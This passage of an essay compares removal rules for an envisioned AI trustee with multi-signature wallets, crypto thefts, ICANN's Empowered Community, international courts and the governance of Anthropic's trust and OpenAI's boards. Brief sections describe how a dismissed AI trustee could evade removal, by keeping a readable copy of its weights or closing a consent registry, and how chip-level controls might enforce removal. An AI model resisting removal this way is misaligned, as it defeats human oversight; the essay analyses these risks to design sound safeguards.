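The same tools can express rules that treat some holders differently. For example, a charter could require agreement from two of three blocs of states and from either a court or a citizens' panel. To build this from shares, the dealer splits the secret 7 into two random numbers that add up to it, say 3 and 4. The three blocs receive shares of the 3 under a 2-of-3 rule, while the court and the panel each receive the 4. Any two blocs can recover the 3, but they need the court or the panel to supply the 4. A programmable wallet can apply the same condition in its code.

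This rule requires approval from three of the five bodies, but only six of the ten possible trios qualify. The three blocs cannot remove a trustee by themselves, and neither can one bloc with the court and the panel. Removals are also easier to block. Two blocs can stop one, and so can the court and the panel together, whereas a plain 3-of-5 rule takes three refusals. If the bodies are independent and as accurate as in the earlier examples, the mixed rule removes a bad trustee with probability 0.86 and a good one with probability 0.005, compared with 0.94 and 0.009 under the plain 3-of-5 rule.

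Shamir suggested a simpler way to treat holders differently, by giving senior people more shares. In his example, a company's president gets three, each vice-president two and each executive one. No allocation of shares can reproduce the mixed rule. Two blocs and the court can remove the trustee but three blocs cannot, so the court must have more shares than a bloc. By the same reasoning, the panel must also have more shares than a bloc. But two blocs and the court can remove the trustee while one bloc, the court and the panel cannot, so a bloc must have more shares than the panel, which is a contradiction. A charter meant to achieve this kind of balance has to state the two conditions separately.

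### Thefts with enough valid signatures

Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game *Axie Infinity*. Its *bridge* held players' money as they moved it between blockchains. In 2022 the bridge required approval from five of nine *validators*, the computers that check transfers. The game's maker, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, attackers compromised one employee and reached all four through the company's systems. The fifth approval came from the validator of Axie DAO, a community organisation that had let Sky Mavis sign for it during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission.

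On 23 March 2022 the attackers used these five approvals to take cryptocurrency that Molly White, who writes about the industry's failures, valued at more than $625 million. Nobody noticed until six days later, when a user could not make a withdrawal. Although the rule required five of nine approvals, breaking into one company was enough to get them.

Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis first said it would require approval from eight of nine validators. If Sky Mavis had kept running four of the nine, this rule would have made theft harder, but a failure at Sky Mavis alone could have stopped every withdrawal. The company also began adding validators, with a long-term goal of more than 100, but adding them helps only if separate organisations run them.

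The theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 was larger, at about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed it to North Korea, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025). This time the attackers did not need to steal the signers' keys. Benjamin's *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft* describes a fake interface that imitated Safe Wallet, the software Bybit used for signing. It showed the signers a routine transfer, but the instruction they approved replaced the code that governed the wallet, so the thieves could empty it without any more signatures. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* notes that employees realised something was wrong only after the money had gone.

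Adding signers would have helped little if they had all relied on the same screen. A better defence is for each signer to check the instruction on a separate device, with software from a different supplier. The bodies that decide whether to remove an AI trustee would need a similar precaution. If a shared secretariat summarises the evidence, whoever controls it can mislead them all, so each body should receive the original records and the exact text of the removal order.

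Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, had a much higher threshold, but thieves took $12 million from it in 2026. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that signing required 100 of 150 validators, each of which was supposed to hold only part of a key that changed every three days. The theft nevertheless had a valid signature. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed but had not published the explanation when White wrote. A flaw in software that all the validators ran seems more likely than 100 separate break-ins.

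The largest theft so far was from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, when attackers took about $6.3 billion, most of it within 20 minutes. The analytics firm TRM Labs concluded that they had compromised the system that authorises transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). They may never have stolen a key. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had also blamed for the Bybit theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The public accounts concern the system that issued the instructions, so the case is better evidence about hijacked signing than about any particular signature threshold.

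Companies that issue digital dollars, such as Tether and Circle, froze roughly half of the stolen assets. Nobody could freeze the bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. A single company's power to freeze assets limited the damage after other controls had failed. A body that could briefly pause an AI system would be similarly useful if a captured group had just installed its own trustee, but it could also disrupt a good trustee's work.

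### Money that nobody can move

All of those thefts were forms of capture, but the failure of the Parity wallets in November 2017 was a deadlock. Hundreds of multi-signature wallets relied on one shared piece of code, which its makers had left without an owner. A user made himself its owner and then deleted it. According to Parity's account, quoted by Sophos, this blocked 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. The owners still had their keys, but the code that acted on their signatures no longer existed. The law firm Proskauer notes that someone had pointed out the weakness and recommended a fix that August.

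A researcher told Fortune (2017) that the only way to restore the wallets was a *hard fork*, a change to the network's rules that the people running its computers would have to adopt. They never agreed to one, and the money stayed locked. A removal rule could fail in the same way if it depended on one office, such as a registry where the key-holders file their consents. A trustee who could close the registry could block its own removal without capturing any key-holder.

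A simple mistake can also cause deadlock. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main society of cryptographers, ran an election in which three trustees each held part of the key needed to count the votes. All three parts were necessary, and one trustee lost his. Nobody could read the result, so the society had to hold the election again, and it changed the rule to require only two of the three parts.

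Most of the famous losses are thefts, but shared control probably ends in deadlock more often than those cases suggest. A large theft is visible on a public blockchain within minutes, while a wallet whose owners have lost their keys looks the same as one whose owners are choosing not to spend.

### Delays, replacement keys and public ceremonies

Many systems publish an approved instruction and wait a fixed period before carrying it out, so that others can inspect and cancel it. This helps only if someone is watching. A one-day delay would not have stopped the Ronin theft, which nobody noticed for six days, but it might have stopped the Bybit theft, which staff discovered soon after the transfer. If the removal of an AI trustee were delayed in this way, the trustee's powers would also need to be suspended in the meantime, as South Korea does with an impeached president.

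Holders can also replace their shares regularly without changing the secret. In the example with the 13-hour clock, they could add a second random line that starts from zero, say 5x. The shares 11, 2 and 6 then become 3, 12 and 8, and any two of the new shares still give 7. A thief who had stolen the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would calculate a slope of 1 and the wrong secret, 10. The thief therefore has to steal enough shares between one replacement and the next. Drawing a new citizens' panel for each case would have a similar effect, because a bribe paid to the previous panel would be wasted. Replacing shares does not protect against a flaw that exposes the current key, as Chainflip's probably did.

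Some wallets have *recovery holders*, who can replace a lost key, often after a waiting period in which the owner can object. This protects against accidents but gives attackers a second way to gain control of the wallet. If a charter let a substitute court act when the original had stopped functioning, the substitute would need to be as independent as the original, or an outsider would try to disable the original to deal with the substitute instead.

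The most public use of shared signing protects the internet's naming system. Computers check that a web address leads to the right place by using a chain of signatures that begins with one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, normally holds a signing ceremony every three months at one of two guarded sites in the United States. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to that site must be present to unlock the device that contains the key. Seven other volunteers hold pieces of a code that protects the backups, and any five of them can restore the code. The participants follow a published script and broadcast the event, so outsiders can check each step against the script.

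In February 2020 a safe would not open, and the ceremony had to wait several days for a locksmith. The delay did no harm, because each ceremony produces signatures for months ahead. When the pandemic restricted travel that spring, the organisers produced enough signatures for nine months. Nobody can approve a trustee's removal in advance like this, because there must first be an accusation. But the key-holders could sign the final order in public, which would make a forged or misunderstood order easier to catch.

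Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has rules for dismissing the people who hold its keys. Owners of its tokens elect a Security Council of twelve, and nine members together can change the network's software immediately in an emergency. Nine members can also vote to remove a member before their term ends. Token owners can do the same with five sixths of the votes cast, if the votes in favour represent at least a tenth of all eligible tokens.

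Either route is enough to remove a member, so a member who wants to stay has to survive both. Impeachment, by contrast, requires both chambers to agree. Arbitrum compensates with a high threshold on each route, but nine members acting together could still expel the other three. The network's ability to intervene also has practical uses. The network froze $30.5 million of the money stolen from Binance, according to figures compiled by White and quoted in *Binance Heist* (Tsai, 2026).

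### Signatures for AI chips and model weights

Several recent proposals would apply shared signing to AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system for AI chips that could enforce agreed rules on their use. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers chips that would block the training of models above a certain size unless the models pass safety checks. New rules would require approving signatures, and the old rules would otherwise remain, which could give states falling behind in AI a lasting say over its use. A state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing some without the system, though others would have time to react. Under Forethought's plan, founding states would jointly control the decryption of model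 weights, which applies the same principle to the model itself. Chips with the security system could in theory carry out a removal too, if a new rule made them stop accepting the dismissed trustee's instructions and accept the successor's.

### What a signature cannot do

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a key approved a particular instruction. It does not show that the signer understood the instruction, as the Bybit theft demonstrated, or was free to refuse. This matters less for spending money, which owners may do for good or bad reasons, than for removing a trustee for cause, which requires a judgement about evidence. The bodies should therefore sign only after a hearing and published findings. There should also be a way to reverse a mistaken removal, as an appeal court can overturn a mistaken judgment. By contrast, reversing a completed blockchain payment usually requires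 the recipient's cooperation or a hard fork.

The other limit is enforcement. Bitcoins exist only as entries in a record that thousands of computers maintain, and those computers reject any payment without the right signatures. A model's weights, however, are a file, and anyone with a readable copy and enough ordinary chips can run it without consulting the key-holders. A cryptographic removal would therefore work only if the trustee had no such copy, or if every suitable chip checked for current authorisation. Even if every key-holder had signed the removal, it would fail if the data-centre operators switched off the check and kept taking orders from the dismissed trustee.

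## Has any global institution required several bodies to agree on a removal?

A few have, and the closest match to an AI trustee is the board of ICANN, the non-profit that holds the root key signing ceremonies. No electorate chooses the board, which oversees a resource that nearly everyone uses. Until 2016, a contract with the United States government helped hold ICANN accountable. The people who planned the end of that contract wanted a replacement that no single government or industry could control.

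The Empowered Community is a legal association of five groups that can dismiss ICANN's directors. Three of the groups come from the naming and numbering system: the regional registries that hand out internet addresses, the managers of country codes such as .fr, and the businesses and others with an interest in generic names such as .com. The other two are the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents individual users, and the Governmental Advisory Committee.

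### Three ways to remove a director

ICANN has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight, the community's groups pick seven, and the president gets a seat automatically, according to BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims*. The removal rule depends on who picked the director.

| Target | Support needed to reach a public forum | Support needed for removal |
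|---|---|---|
| A nominating committee's director | Two groups | Three groups, with no more than one objecting |
| A group's own director | That group | Three quarters of that group |
| The whole board except the president | Three groups | Four groups, with no more than one objecting |

Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), an individual can seek to recall the board by petitioning one of the groups, which has 21 days to accept. That group then has seven days to find two more supporters. A public forum follows within 21 days, and each group has another 21 days to support the recall, object or abstain. The process takes at most 70 days, unless the forum waits for ICANN's next public meeting. The directors keep their powers throughout.

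The petition must give reasons, but the groups that share the power of removal can use it at will, without proving misconduct. During the drafting, Tonkin, then a director, accepted that a vote to remove should be enough without a fixed list of grounds.

The limit of one objection adds nothing to a board recall, because if four of the five groups support it, only one is left to object. The limit matters more for removing a director chosen by a nominating committee. If all five groups take a side, removal needs four supporters, because three would leave two objecting. Three are enough only if at least one group abstains. The bylaws count silence as abstention, so two groups that want to keep such a director must both object explicitly.

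The seven directors whom the groups pick are in a weaker position. They have a legal duty to serve ICANN as a whole, but one group can remove each of them, which brings back the problem of the single remover. ALAC's *Cross Community Working Group on Enhancing ICANN Accountability 2nd Draft Report* (2015) records one participant's worry about "reducing directors to lapdogs" and another's rejection of a minority proposal to let a single group recall the entire board.

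If a case against an individual director fails after the forum, nobody can use the same procedure against that director again during the term. This prevents harassment, but it also gives the director's friends a reason to bring a weak case early. A failed recall of the whole board doesn't protect directors in this way.

The groups also have their own internal thresholds. A guideline from the country-code group, the ccNSO (2026), requires 14 councillors to support a recall, including at least one from each of ICANN's five regions. The council has 18 members, three from each region and three appointed by the nominating committee. The three councillors from one region can therefore withhold the group's support even if the other fifteen agree. Someone who wanted to protect the board would need to win over only those three people and one other group.

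ICANN avoided the flaw in Hungary's constitution. Its board can't rewrite the removal rules alone, because at least three groups must support any change and no more than one can object.

### The dispute over the governments' vote

The Governmental Advisory Committee also advises ICANN's board. If the board followed the committee's advice and the other groups objected, governments would be judging the result of their own advice, like Hamilton's senators trying a president over a treaty they had approved. The planners of the new system therefore proposed the *carve-out*, which would exclude the committee from votes on such challenges.

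Kavouss Arasteh (2016), Iran's representative on the committee, pointed out that without the governments only four groups remain, so a rule requiring four supporters would require unanimity. Lowering the number to three would solve that problem, but Arasteh objected that fewer than half of ICANN's seven supporting and advisory bodies could then dismiss the whole board. Two of the seven were technical committees with no vote on removal.

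The board also resisted the lower number. Its chairman, Steve Crocker, wrote in a statement reproduced by Domain Mondo (2016) that the real issue was whether one part of the community was being pushed aside. Cavalli (2016), in *Minority Opinion*, objected to the final proposal on behalf of sixteen governments, including Brazil, France and Russia. By contrast, Gross (2016), in *Dissent of Member Robin Gross to CCWG-Accountability Report*, argued that giving governments any vote in the Empowered Community turned them from advisers into decision-makers.

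ICANN's *CCWG ACCT Meeting #85* notes record the compromise that ended the dispute. The governments lose their vote on a recall, and the threshold falls from four bodies to three, only if an independent review panel has already found that the board broke ICANN's rules by following the governments' advice.

The last two columns of this table use the same probabilities as the earlier examples (0.8 for a bad officeholder and 0.1 for a good one).

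| Rule for a recall | Groups that can block it | Chance of removing a bad board | Chance of removing a good board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.0005 |
| 4 of 4 (governments excluded, same threshold) | 1 | 0.41 | 0.0001 |
| 3 of 4 (governments excluded, lower threshold) | 2 | 0.82 | 0.0037 |

With the lower threshold, it still takes two refusals to block a recall. The change also makes a wrongful recall about eight times as likely, but the panel's finding, which the table leaves out, offsets this. In effect, the compromise replaces the governments' key with one held by an independent panel. If an AI trustee's charter excluded key-holders with a conflict of interest, it would need a similar adjustment, or each exclusion would make the trustee harder to remove.

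If the governments abstained on an ordinary recall, all four of the other groups would have to support it, which is the outcome the compromise was meant to avoid. The governments did abstain in July 2026, when the other four groups approved changes to ICANN's most protected bylaws, as BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* reports. A large committee of governments often struggles to agree on a position, so including one among the deciding bodies is risky when the threshold is high.

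### A decade without a removal

By late 2026 the Empowered Community had not removed a director or recalled the board. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*, the Community's only real functions before that article had been to approve board appointments and the budget.

ALAC has twice tried to use milder powers. In June 2025 it petitioned to have the board reconsider its delay of a review of ICANN's accountability. *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency* (Murphy, 2025) reported that no group had tried this since 2016. The petition needed the support of one other group to reach a public forum. The chair of the country-code group declined to support it in *Decision whether to support ALAC Community Reconsideration Request* (Reynoso, 2025). She shared the concern about how the reviews were going, but her group wanted to rethink the whole system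 before another review started. No other group supported the petition either, and it lapsed on 11 July.

In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), ALAC then tried to block a bylaw change on the timing of the same reviews. It again needed the support of one more group and found none. The process ended in June, as Wheeler (2026) announced in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*.

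The other groups had honest reasons to disagree about reviews, so these failures don't show that the groups would protect a corrupt board. They do show a weakness in the order of the steps, because the public forum takes place only after enough groups have backed a petition. An accuser therefore has to win allies before the case is heard in public. A recall would be harder still, because it needs two allies within seven days. BTW Media suggests holding a hearing at the earlier stage without lowering the final threshold. The same change would suit the removal of an AI trustee.

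The groups were also slow to prepare. The country-code group did not circulate draft procedures for removing directors until March 2026 (Boswinkel, *Review ccNSO Guideline Board Recall and Director removal processes*), almost ten years after the power came into force. Its public summary, ICANN's *Board Recall*, says that a recall petition needs support from one other group, but the bylaws require two. A group that relied on the summary could have its petition fail because of this clerical mistake.

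### Why the criminal court treats judges and prosecutors differently

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for crimes such as genocide, has a stricter rule for removing its judges. Two thirds of the other judges must recommend the removal, and two thirds of the member states must then vote for it in a secret ballot. The grounds are serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty, or inability to do the job.

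The court has eighteen judges, so a recommendation requires the votes of 12 of the other 17. Removal then requires the votes of 84 of the 125 member states (as of 2025). Both thresholds are based on the full membership, so a state's absence has the same effect as a vote against removal. Six judges or 42 states can block a removal.

The states cannot remove a judge unless the other judges recommend it, which protects a judge whose rulings have angered governments. But judges may be reluctant to condemn someone they work with every day. The states have never removed a judge this way.

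The states can remove the prosecutor on their own, by a majority of all members (63 of 125). It makes sense to leave the judges out because the prosecutor argues cases before them, and a prosecutor who needed their goodwill to stay in office would find it harder to challenge their decisions. The lower threshold also matches how the prosecutor is chosen, since a majority of the states elects the prosecutor, while judges need two thirds of the votes cast to be elected.

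But this leaves the prosecutor dependent on governments whose own leaders may be under investigation. In February 2025 the United States, which is not a member, sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May he went on leave while United Nations investigators examined an allegation of sexual misconduct, which he denied. States need to be able to act on a well-founded complaint, but others may welcome the same complaint as a way to punish a prosecutor for bringing cases. A finding from an independent body would help to separate legitimate removal from retaliation, so requiring a second body's agreement is useful even when the judges are the wrong people to give it.

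### Chambers at the seabed authority

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares seabed minerals beyond national borders "the common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority, which manages them, is therefore a trustee for everyone, in much the same way an AI trustee would be.

The Council of the International Seabed Authority has 36 member states. Major consumers of the minerals found in the seabed, major investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of those minerals each form a chamber of four. The developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth chamber. When the Council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three of the four major investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

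This rule governs decisions such as regulations, not the removal of an officeholder, but part of it would suit a removal. A chamber can block a decision only by opposing it, so a chamber that is absent or evenly split blocks nothing. Under such a rule, an AI trustee could not stay in office merely because some key-holders were slow. The choice of chambers would suit a removal less well because, like Calhoun's scheme, it gives a veto to those with the most at stake.

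The chambers of the Authority's Council make it hard to pass a regulation, and they also make it hard to block a mining plan. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan goes ahead.

The Authority can also suspend a member state's rights for gross and persistent violations, but only after a specialised chamber of judges has found the violations, the Council has recommended suspension and the Assembly of all member states has agreed. This is a 3-of-3 rule, and the Authority has never used it. Members who wanted a new secretary-general in 2024 didn't need a removal procedure, because Michael Lodge's term was ending. The Assembly elected Leticia Carvalho instead by 79 votes to 34.

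### A court that decides and an institution that applies

To remove one of the European Union's most senior officials, one body must apply and another must decide. The Court of Justice can compulsorily retire a member of the European Commission, the Union's executive, who commits serious misconduct or can no longer do the job. Either the Commission itself or a simple majority of the national governments must first apply to the Court. A commissioner therefore avoids compulsory retirement only if neither applies or the Court refuses.

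Only colleagues can bring a case to remove a member of the European Central Bank's executive board. This prevents governments that dislike the bank's interest rates from starting one, but it also means no outsider can start one if the bank's leaders protect one another.

The Court has never removed a sitting commissioner for misconduct. The best-known case concerned Édith Cresson, who had given her dentist a paid post as an adviser. She left office with the rest of the Commission in 1999, the case reached the Court in 2004, and in 2006 the judges found that she had breached her duties but let her keep her full pension. The procedure is rare partly because a commissioner must resign if the Commission's president asks, so a president who has lost confidence in a colleague does not need the Court.

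A related case shows how much a court depends on evidence from others. In 2018 Latvia barred the governor of its central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties during a bribery investigation. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not provided enough evidence. In 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery, which he denied. The Court of Justice may have been right on the evidence it had, but a court whose agreement is required to remove an AI trustee would need the power to demand records itself.

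### What does an unused power prove?

As with impeachment, a record of few or no removals may mean either that the threat of removal works or that the rule is unworkable. A rough calculation shows how little one can infer from such a record.

Suppose ICANN's board has a 2% chance each year of behaving badly enough to deserve recall. If the 4-of-5 rule then leads to a recall 74% of the time, as in the table above, the chance of seeing no recall in ten years is about 86%. If it leads to a recall only 5% of the time, the chance is about 99%. Ten years without a recall should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion of the rule.

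Cases in which another body has already established serious misconduct would be much better evidence of whether the threat of removal works, but ICANN has had none. The threat probably works if officeholders in that position resign before the vote, and probably does not if they stay and the key-holders do nothing.

It would also help to know whether officeholders change course when a key-holder threatens to act. In 2020, for example, ICANN's board blocked the sale of the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm after months of protest. The board may have feared a recall, but California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN as a charity, had also urged it to refuse. BTW Media proposes that the groups publish every petition they receive, accept or reject, and that ICANN record which concerns led the board to change a decision. If the board made several concessions after threats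 of recall, with no other pressure on it, that would be good evidence of deterrence.

The bodies that must agree on a removal can test whether the process works without waiting for a scandal, by rehearsing it with an invented case. A rehearsal would show whether each body can decide within the deadline and whether they all understand the rules the same way. At ICANN, it would probably have exposed the missing procedures years earlier. Those gaps are the strongest sign so far that the recall power was not ready for use, and a board that knew of them had less reason to fear removal.

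## How can today's AI trustees be removed?

Five groups outside ICANN's board can dismiss its directors. The closest equivalents at AI companies are the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the directors of the OpenAI Foundation. Both groups largely choose their own members. Anthropic has detailed rules about who can weaken its trust, but outsiders have few ways to dismiss its trustees or the Foundation's directors.

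### How an Anthropic trustee loses office

Anthropic's trust has five seats, and its main power is to choose most of the company's directors. The company could limit a bad trust by replacing the trustees, ending the trust or reducing its powers. Different people control each of these options.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A trustee therefore seems to need a fresh vote each year to stay, whereas the usual default is to stay unless removed. But the voters are the trustee's own colleagues, and if a majority of them were captured, they could re-elect one another and drop anyone who objected.

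Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. When it announced his appointment, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees are independent of its management and investors and own no shares in the company. Owning no shares removes one obvious motive for bias, but it doesn't give anyone outside the trust a way to correct a bad choice.

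A court might be able to remove today's AI trustees. Delaware's Court of Chancery can generally remove a trustee who commits a serious breach of trust, but only if someone with the right to sue asks it to. Morley and colleagues note that this right belongs to the company and its large, long-standing stockholders. If the trustees neglected safety in a way that made the company money, neither the company nor those stockholders would have much reason to sue.

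### What it took to change the trust's powers

The rules for changing the trust's powers come much closer to a multi-key design. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, published the thresholds in the company's charter. An amendment affecting the trust needed approval from both the board and the stockholders. The stockholders' approval required either the separate agreement of three groups or a very large share of all votes. The thresholds rose in November 2025.

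| Consent needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| *Alternative to those three:* all votes except the trust's | 75% | 85% |
| Board of directors, in either case | 75% | 75% |

Preferred stock is the kind start-ups usually sell to investors, and Series A is the batch from Anthropic's first large funding round. The table leaves out non-voting preferred stock.

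The first route is a 4-of-4 rule, because the founders, two groups of investors and the board must all consent. Founders with slightly more than a quarter of the founders' voting stock could block it. The second route lets stockholders override the founders' refusal, but not the board's.

The board's consent matters most, because the trust chooses most of the directors. At the time the board had five seats, so 75% meant four directors, and two could block an amendment. It now has seven, and the same percentage would mean six directors, so two could still block an amendment. The trust fills four of the seven seats and can dismiss the directors in them, so under these rules it could expect to stop any amendment it disliked unless at least three of those four defied it.

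This protects trustees from the company whether they are faithful or not. The 2024 thresholds applied only to the trust's powers. Even if every stockholder and director had agreed to amend the charter, the amendment would not by itself have changed who the trustees were.

The trust can also lose influence without any amendment, by leaving seats empty. It had planned to choose its first director in September 2023, but the company didn't announce the choice until May 2024. As loops points out, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The trust could have filled the seat, but until it did, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could decide any vote that split the board evenly.

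### Where is the override?

Anthropic has long said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It calls these provisions a "failsafe". The charter thresholds don't fit that description well, because changes also need the consent of a board on which directors chosen by the trust hold most seats. The AI Lab Watch post suggested that the company might have been describing the trust agreement, a separate document that was then secret.

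Two years later, loops went further and concluded that any power of stockholders to override the trust had to be in the trust agreement. The charter, which had been amended by then, gave them no such power. It allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. The conclusion in loops is the better inference from the charter as it stood before the company went public.

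Anthropic made the previously secret agreement public on 26 October 2026, when it filed it with the US financial regulator as an exhibit to its application to sell shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Commentators on the filing have not settled whether the current override is in the agreement, in the new charter or split between them, or exactly whose consent it requires.

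It matters which document a rule is in because each document has its own amendment rule. If stockholders can rewrite the trust agreement without the board, the board's 75% threshold in the charter would protect the trust no better than the Constitutional Court's say over removal protected Hungary's president.

### Three special kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, divides control among several classes of stock. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company amended the filing before the listing, so some details may have changed. But Stokel-Walker's article from the day of the listing gives the same division of power between the trust and the founders.

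| Class | Main holders | What the holders vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters and the other three directors, with 50.1% of the votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
| A | The public and the co-founders | The same matters as Class F, with the remaining 49.9% |
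| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing |

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the general votes however many new shares the company sells. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven co-founders together own roughly 10% of Anthropic, but they control a majority of the general votes.

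If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. Only continuing founders count towards the majority, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If four founders left, two of the remaining three could therefore control just over half of the general votes.

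KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that when the Class F share disappears, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Many companies once used this structure to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win at least two elections to replace most of the board. Under Delaware law, stockholders can usually remove the directors of such a board only for cause. Outside investors would gain voting power after the founders left, but could use it to replace the board only slowly.

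### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Whether this is right depends on what they want to do.

Founders and employees can't use an ordinary election to take away the trust's power to fill four board seats. The Class F share gives no say over those four directors, and the employees' Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters. The share classes also don't give founders or employees a vote on who serves as a trustee.

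They may be able to take away the trust's share or change what it can do. KSL reports that the company has planned for the possibility that the Class T share ceases to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility", so the trust's power may not be permanent. The employees' shares must also have some purpose. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, while Popular AI refers to votes on "specified protections".

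The old thresholds also depended on groups of preferred stock, which companies usually convert into common stock when they go public. Anthropic would then have needed new groups to replace them, and founders and employees are natural candidates. This is an inference from how public listings normally work, but it fits Mowshowitz's reading well.

The reading is therefore probably right about the trust's powers, though the exact threshold is unclear. There is no good evidence that the reading applies to dismissing trustees. If the rule does require both founders and employees to agree, it is a 2-of-2 rule on paper, and either group can save the trust by refusing.

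In practice the two groups are not very independent. The founders run the company and can influence employees' pay, promotion and continued employment. Rijo's article on the exhibits adds that employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor. Former employees at rival companies could be among the best-informed critics of the founders, but they would have no vote. (The rule also stops competitors from gaining votes by hiring Anthropic's staff, which is a sensible reason for it.)

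Outside investors have lost influence. Under the 2024 charter, a large enough coalition of investors might have met the alternative threshold of 85% of all votes against the founders' wishes. If that threshold still applied to ordinary stockholders, nobody could reach it now without the founders' 50.1%.

### Who can remove OpenAI's directors?

OpenAI's rule for its company directors is simpler. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company but alone can appoint and remove all its directors, without the agreement of the investors who own the other 74%. Stokel-Walker traces this power to an agreement with California's attorney general.

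The sole power to dismiss is meant to give the Foundation control, since the Foundation is supposed to make the company serve its mission. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be judging themselves. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote.

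The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. A halt could prevent harm while a dispute over a director continues, and the committee doesn't have to prove misconduct to order one.

It is less clear who can remove a director of the Foundation, which has no shareholders to vote one out. A majority of the directors can apparently dismiss a colleague, as happened in November 2023, when the non-profit's board still governed the whole organisation directly. If that rule is unchanged, only people they helped to choose can remove the Foundation's directors, much as with Anthropic's trustees.

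### The board that won the vote

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him and the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. No other body had to agree, and no rule required a hearing first.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees had a financial reason to want the dispute over quickly, because a planned deal would have let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion for OpenAI.

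Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors were the trustees in this case, with a legal duty to put the organisation's mission ahead of profit. Nobody outside the board had the formal power to dismiss them, but the staff and Microsoft were able to force them out because the board would have controlled very little if nearly all the employees had left.

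The events do not show that the board was right to dismiss Altman. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The events also do not show that a board can never dismiss a popular chief executive, because these directors gave employees and investors almost no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. They published nothing like the detailed findings of South Korea's Constitutional Court.

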